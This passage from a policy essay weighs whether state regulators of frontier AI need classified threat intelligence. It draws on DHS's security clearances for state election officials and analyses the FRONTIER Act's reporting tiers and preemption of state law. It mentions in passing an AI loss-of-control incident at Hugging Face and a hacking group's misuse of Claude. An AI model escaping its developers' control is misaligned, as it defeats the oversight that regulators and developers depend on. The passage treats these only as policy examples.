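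DHS offered to sponsor clearances for up to three officials in each state, or 150 people in all. Fourteen months after the designation, only about 20 of them had clearances, according to Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen's testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee (Axios, *Nielsen*, 2018). In July 2018 the DHS Office of Inspector General counted 87 clearances among 100 eligible officials, though 44 of them were interim. By August, three months before the midterm elections, DHS had cleared 92 people, about three-fifths of the 150.

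The 43 full clearances took four months on average and nine months at the longest, while the interim ones took about two months. Another agency carried out the background investigations, but only four employees at DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis processed the requests, and they served about 5,000 state, local and tribal personnel.

DHS avoided the delay with one-day "read-ins," which let officials with a need to know receive classified information without waiting for a clearance. The Senate Intelligence Committee reports that by late 2017 all state election officials had received either a read-in or an interim Secret clearance. Nielsen's much lower figure the following March presumably counted only full clearances. The federal government can therefore brief uncleared state officials fairly quickly if it wants to. But a read-in lasts a day, so an official who hears something alarming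 afterward has no way to follow it up.

### What the classified briefings added

In February 2018, DHS, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave election officials a Secret-level briefing during a conference in Washington. Amy Cohen, who directed the National Association of State Election Directors, told the Senate committee that the briefing had not answered every question but was "incredibly valuable," and that it showed how seriously DHS took the officials' concerns. But some other officials told the inspector general that they had attended a classified briefing and learned nothing the news media had not already reported.

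These accounts may differ because they describe different briefings, or because some people had followed the news more closely than others. They also fit the committee's warning that newcomers to classified information often expect too much of it. The committee wrote that, at the Secret level, officials were likely to see little more than limited context for the government's conclusions.

Cleared officials also had trouble using what they heard. GAO describes two reviews of federal support for the 2018 elections, one by RAND and one by CISA, which led that support. They found that the classified briefings did not always include recommendations officials could act on, and that DHS did not always prepare unclassified versions. An official who learned of a danger might therefore be unable to explain it to the uncleared technicians who had to deal with it. In 2016 technicians had been given the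 addresses without the explanation, and clearing officials did not fully solve that problem.

State officials and DHS's partners told the inspector general that the department could take more than two weeks to declassify technical signs of an attack, by which time the information was of little use. DHS often could not speed this up, because only the agency that had classified the information could release it. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Has Secured the Nation's Election Systems, but Work Remains* (2020) still listed inadequate classification authority among the things holding CISA back just before the 2020 election.

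### The election sharing center

Much of what state officials praised required no clearance. In February 2018, CISA and the Center for Internet Security, the parent organization of MS-ISAC, set up a similar center for election offices, the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Membership was free, and all 50 states joined. The number of local members rose from 1,384 at the end of 2018 to 2,267 in November 2019.

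The center sent members alerts and explained technical terms to election administrators without a background in computing. It also helped deploy sensors that detected suspicious traffic, which by the end of 2018 covered election systems serving about 90 percent of registered voters. On Election Day, officials could follow problems in other states through chat rooms that DHS hosted. Officials from all eight states GAO interviewed spoke well of the center's information, though one of the three local offices GAO interviewed found the emails too general.

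DHS also fixed the most basic failure of 2016 by compiling a list of people to notify in each state, including election officials as well as IT staff. Before the 2018 election, it agreed with the states on procedures for reporting incidents and sharing threat information, and 44 states took part in an exercise. By 2020, ten of the eleven state officials whom the DHS Office of Inspector General interviewed said DHS was doing more outreach, and none said otherwise.

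It is hard to tell how much the clearances contributed to this improvement, because DHS introduced them at about the same time as its other measures. The interviews covered few states and measured satisfaction rather than security. But the sensors, the contact list and the alerts would all have worked even if nobody in state government had held a clearance.

### The cuts of 2025

CyberScoop reported that the inspector general later gave CISA generally high marks for supporting state and local election officials. But in early 2025, the Trump administration withdrew much of that support. CISA suspended its election security work for a review, put some of the staff on leave, and stopped funding the election information-sharing center, which the Center for Internet Security then closed. Election offices could still use MS-ISAC, but it soon began charging for membership.

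DHS planned and then paused staff cuts at its Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which had processed election officials' clearances with only four people. Officials keep their clearances when a budget is cut, but they eventually leave office. When the Senate committee interviewed the targeted states, one had a new chief election official who knew little about what had happened in 2016. Each successor needs a new sponsor and a new investigation, so a state's access can disappear within a few years if the federal government loses interest.

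### How far the case applies to AI

Clearing a few AI regulators would be a much smaller job. Three officials each in California, New York and Illinois would make nine people, and at the 2018 average their clearances would take about four months. The federal government would have to start well before it needed the officials cleared, since the export controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. It decided to sponsor election officials after a foreign government attacked systems those officials ran.

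AI regulators do not run the models they regulate. If an intelligence agency found the internet addresses that a foreign service was using to steal model weights, the developer could search its logs for those addresses and block them. A state regulator could do neither, so the agency would have much less reason to tell the state. Regulators usually decide what developers must do, and a list of addresses is little help with that.

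However, the 2016 alerts support the worry that a state AI office without threat information could mistake a serious incident for a routine one. State technicians made that mistake when nobody told them that a foreign government was involved. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought classified context could help, but it also suggested that states might learn to take DHS's warnings more seriously than other warnings.

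States' rules for voting equipment are a closer parallel to AI regulation than their defense of computer networks is. The committee urged states to buy machines that leave a paper record and to audit election results. Researchers had publicly shown in laboratory tests that attackers could tamper with voting machines, so a legislator could understand the case for paper records without a clearance. By March 2018, 35 states required the federal Election Assistance Commission to certify their machines, so they already relied on federal expertise, as SB 1047 would have done for AI. The federal auditors examined how well DHS helped the states, not whether officials with clearances wrote better election rules, so the case offers no real evidence that access improves regulation.

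Access to intelligence also did not settle whether states or the federal government should be in charge of election security. The committee had reviewed the intelligence on the Russian attacks, and its first recommendation was that states should keep the lead in running elections. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the committee, refused to support the report for that reason. He wanted Congress to impose mandatory cybersecurity standards nationwide, arguing that a county IT employee could not be expected to fight Russia's "cyber army." He objected that states lacked the strength to defend themselves, a problem that security clearances would not have solved.

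## The FRONTIER Act and proposals to divide the work

In 2025 and 2026, some advocates of having Congress take over the regulation of frontier AI argued that states were not up to the job, much as Wyden had argued about elections. OpenAI's head of global affairs added that states lack access to secret information. Two House members then wrote a detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its text shows how much a federal regulator would rely on classified information and how much information of any kind states would get.

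### Constitutional structure and "classified systems"

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued against state regulation of frontier AI without mentioning secrecy. In his September 2025 testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025), he said that the Constitution makes the federal government alone responsible for matters affecting the country's economic and political stability, and that states do not gain authority over these matters when Congress fails to act. His main example was biological weapons, which he said AI had made easier to create while defenses lagged behind. He cited a paper, also available to state legislators, in which researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale warned that synthetic pathogens might soon go undetected.

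Frazier also argued that a developer cannot afford 50 separate training runs, so a state that dictates how to train a model changes the product for everyone else. This is a good objection to state rules on training, but it has little force against SB 53, because a company can publish a safety plan without altering its model. Frazier would let states regulate how people use AI, for example through laws on deceptive practices, but his argument would bar them from regulating AI development even if they had all the threat intelligence they wanted.

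OpenAI's Chris Lehane came much closer to making the access argument in *AI raises the stakes for national security*, a February 2026 opinion article for Fox News (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that states acting alone are often forced into a "liability-only approach," which holds companies responsible after harm occurs. He argued that preventing the most serious risks takes technical expertise and "classified systems that only the federal government possesses."

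Lehane did not explain what he meant by classified systems. He may have meant intelligence about attackers or, since he went on to praise CAISI's tests, secure facilities for testing models. He is right about nuclear weapons in either case, but companies and outside researchers test models for dangerous biological and hacking capabilities without classified facilities.

"Liability-only" poorly describes the main state laws on frontier models. SB 53 had been in force for six weeks when Lehane's article appeared, and its duty to publish and follow a safety framework applies before anyone has been hurt. Lehane praised SB 53 and the RAISE Act as steps toward a national standard.

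His argument would have been stronger if he had applied it only to incident reports, most of which the state laws require only after someone has been harmed. But California's legislators accepted that limit to satisfy opponents, not because they lacked classified information.

Lehane compared AI with cars, aircraft, food, medicines and financial markets, all of which the federal government regulates. Federal agencies do most of that work with expert staff and published standards, not intelligence reports. The comparison supports national rules on grounds of expertise and uniformity, which were OpenAI's reasons for opposing SB 1047 in 2024.

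### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). This could have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

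Bullock thinks the draft would have overridden much more state law. He expects courts to consider what a law does as well as how it is worded, so the draft could have overridden any state law that companies can obey only by changing how they develop models. His examples include a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and, less certainly, several states' rules on chatbots for children.

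Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The frontier provisions went into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place duties on developers in three tiers. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

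| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a yearly auditor; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
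| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Have a federally licensed organization judge whether safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a framework that has little in it. Most violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

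The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. These orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on that ground. To repeat the Fable 5 shutdown for that reason, Commerce would have to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity" and offer Anthropic a hearing. However, it might argue that a lesser security concern still justified an export control.

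### How much the federal rules would depend on secrets

Members of Congress can see classified information that state legislators cannot, yet the FRONTIER Act has the same computing threshold as SB 53 and defines a catastrophe by the same casualty and damage figures. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. The shared definitions give no sign that classified information led the sponsors to reject California's choices. This is only modest evidence against the access argument, because the sponsors may have kept familiar numbers to win votes, or may never have asked for intelligence.

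The federal bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly. A developer would have to report any theft of model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would very likely have qualified as a loss of control, but the Chinese group's use of Claude for hacking probably would not have qualified as an incident. On stolen weights, the bill resembles SB 53 before its late amendments, a version that California legislators also wrote without special access to intelligence.

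Threat information would matter most to the bill's test for the largest developers. Their safeguards must make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. But the bill has the licensed private organizations judge this first, and it gives them neither security clearances nor intelligence. They would work mainly from the developer's records, as a state's auditors could.

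Federal officials could consult intelligence agencies when they set minimum requirements, but the bill doesn't require them to. They would also have to propose most rules in public and answer comments, so they would have some of the same difficulty a state agency has in justifying a rule with secret evidence.

The bill mentions classified material only once, where it lets Commerce add a classified annex to its notices to Congress about emergency orders. If a developer challenges a provisional order, the commerce secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied," with no exception for classified information. The secretary might therefore have to show intelligence to the developer's cleared employees, declassify it, or justify the order without it.

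### What states would learn

The bill would let any state attorney general opt in to receive information, including those in the many states without a frontier AI law.

| Information | What an attorney general who opted in would receive |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | A copy |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | A copy |
| Yearly compliance audits | A redacted copy |
| Verification reports on very large developers | Probably a redacted copy |
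| Unredacted safety frameworks | Nothing |
| Commerce's notices to Congress about emergency orders | Nothing, though Commerce must publish final orders with any necessary redactions |
| Federal threat information | Nothing |

The entry for verification reports is uncertain because one clause, which doesn't mention redactions, lets attorneys general opt in to the reports, while another requires developers to send the attorneys general redacted copies. Only federal officials have an express right to the full text. A state attorney general who thought a redaction excessive could ask the under secretary to review it, and the under secretary would have 30 days to decide.

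The opt-in would give states more company information than their own laws do. An attorney general could learn of a theft of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone, and would also receive the summaries of internal use.

But the bill has weaknesses. States would opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write, and if the under secretary wrote none, states could have no working procedure for opting in. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, but the bill sets no deadline for passing the report to a state. New York and Illinois, whose laws require developers to report directly to the state within 72 hours, might therefore learn of incidents later than they would under those laws. The bill also doesn't specify whether an attorney general may share a report with the state's emergency or homeland security office.

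A developer that supplied a new model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could delay publishing its report on the model if it sent the report to the under secretary. A restricted release like that of Claude Mythos Preview might qualify. The opt-in does not cover these delayed reports, so state officials might know less than federal officials about a model already in use.

A state attorney general who had opted in could sue developers for violating the federal rules. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. States could thus help enforce standards that federal officials had perhaps used intelligence to calibrate. But they would have no right to intelligence that might help them decide which company to investigate.

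### Section 9(b) and the change to a floor

In return, states would lose much of their power to write their own rules. Section 9(b) of the July bill would stop them from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the provision is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. California might argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they were already in force. Developers would point to that summary and to the bill's ban on enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

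This bar is much narrower than the one in the June draft, and the consumer group Public Knowledge began supporting the bill after the change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But Section 9(b) has no end date, while the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years.

The bar covers the duties for which states need the least secret information. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring a safety plan but not from limiting what a model may do or, like SB 1047, forbidding the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer could still argue that such a limit or ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and a court might agree. Preemption designed around the access argument would instead block those limits and bans and let states require safety plans. The sponsors seem to have had the simpler aim of displacing state rules on the subjects that the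 federal bill covers.

California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they protect disclosures by employees and the bar concerns disclosures by developers. But a state probably could not require developers to offer their models for a federal nuclear test, because the bar also covers any requirement that a developer give outsiders access to a model to assess catastrophic risk.

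On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that replaced this bar with what she called "floor preemption," as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Ten days later, she had not released the full text.

A floor as high as the July bill's requirements would do little to protect existing state laws, because California's reporting deadline is longer than the bill's and all three states have a narrower rule on stolen weights. It would mainly protect future laws. Courts might also have trouble deciding which law was "more protective." For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, making its law stricter in one respect and looser in another.

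A federal floor would answer part of the argument about states' lack of access to classified information. Federal officials who knew of a secret danger could raise the minimum, which would benefit people in every state without showing their legislators the evidence. A state that lacked the evidence could then err only by being too strict. That risk would still trouble Ball and Rozenshtein, who worried about the cost to a strategically important industry.

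### Other ways to divide the work

Bullock wants to build federal capacity as soon as possible because he thinks serious regulation may become necessary within a few years. But he opposed the June draft because it would have blocked state laws from 2027 through 2029, when the risks may be harder to deny. He thought a "one-to-one" trade would be reasonable, in which Congress displaced the state frontier laws only in exchange for strong federal versions of the same duties. The July bill came close to that. By his reasoning, federal advantages justify exclusive federal rules only where Congress has written good ones.

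The National Governors Association's recommendations of November 22, 2026 also leave risks of national scope to the federal government. The access argument applies less to governors than to legislators, because governors can see some classified information. This division of work would reduce a state's need for intelligence when writing rules. The state would still need warnings, because even if Congress writes the rules on biological weapons, the governor has to manage hospitals and police during an attack.

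Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, makes a similar distinction but does not want to wait for Congress. His 2026 bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The passage quoted in the article does not mention classified information. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

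At a conference in Washington on December 1, Fiefia said that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That plan is consistent with his view of the federal role if states are filling a gap until Congress acts. He objected to the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

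Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same audience that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach." He was concerned about companies facing conflicting definitions and duties in different states. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The argument for uniform rules does not depend on secrecy, and Congress could make the rules uniform with either a strict national law or a weak one.

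Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then use ordinary preemption law to settle direct conflicts between state and federal requirements.

If states regulate badly because they cannot see threat information, Congress could also give them a version they can use. Neither Lehane nor Frazier proposed this. The June draft included a renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but the FRONTIER Act does not. Congress could extend the Homeland Security Act's sharing duty beyond terrorism to serious threats involving frontier models. It could also require the under secretary to tell attorneys general which incident reports federal agencies considered urgent. They would not need clearances to receive a one-line notice of that kind.

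In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).
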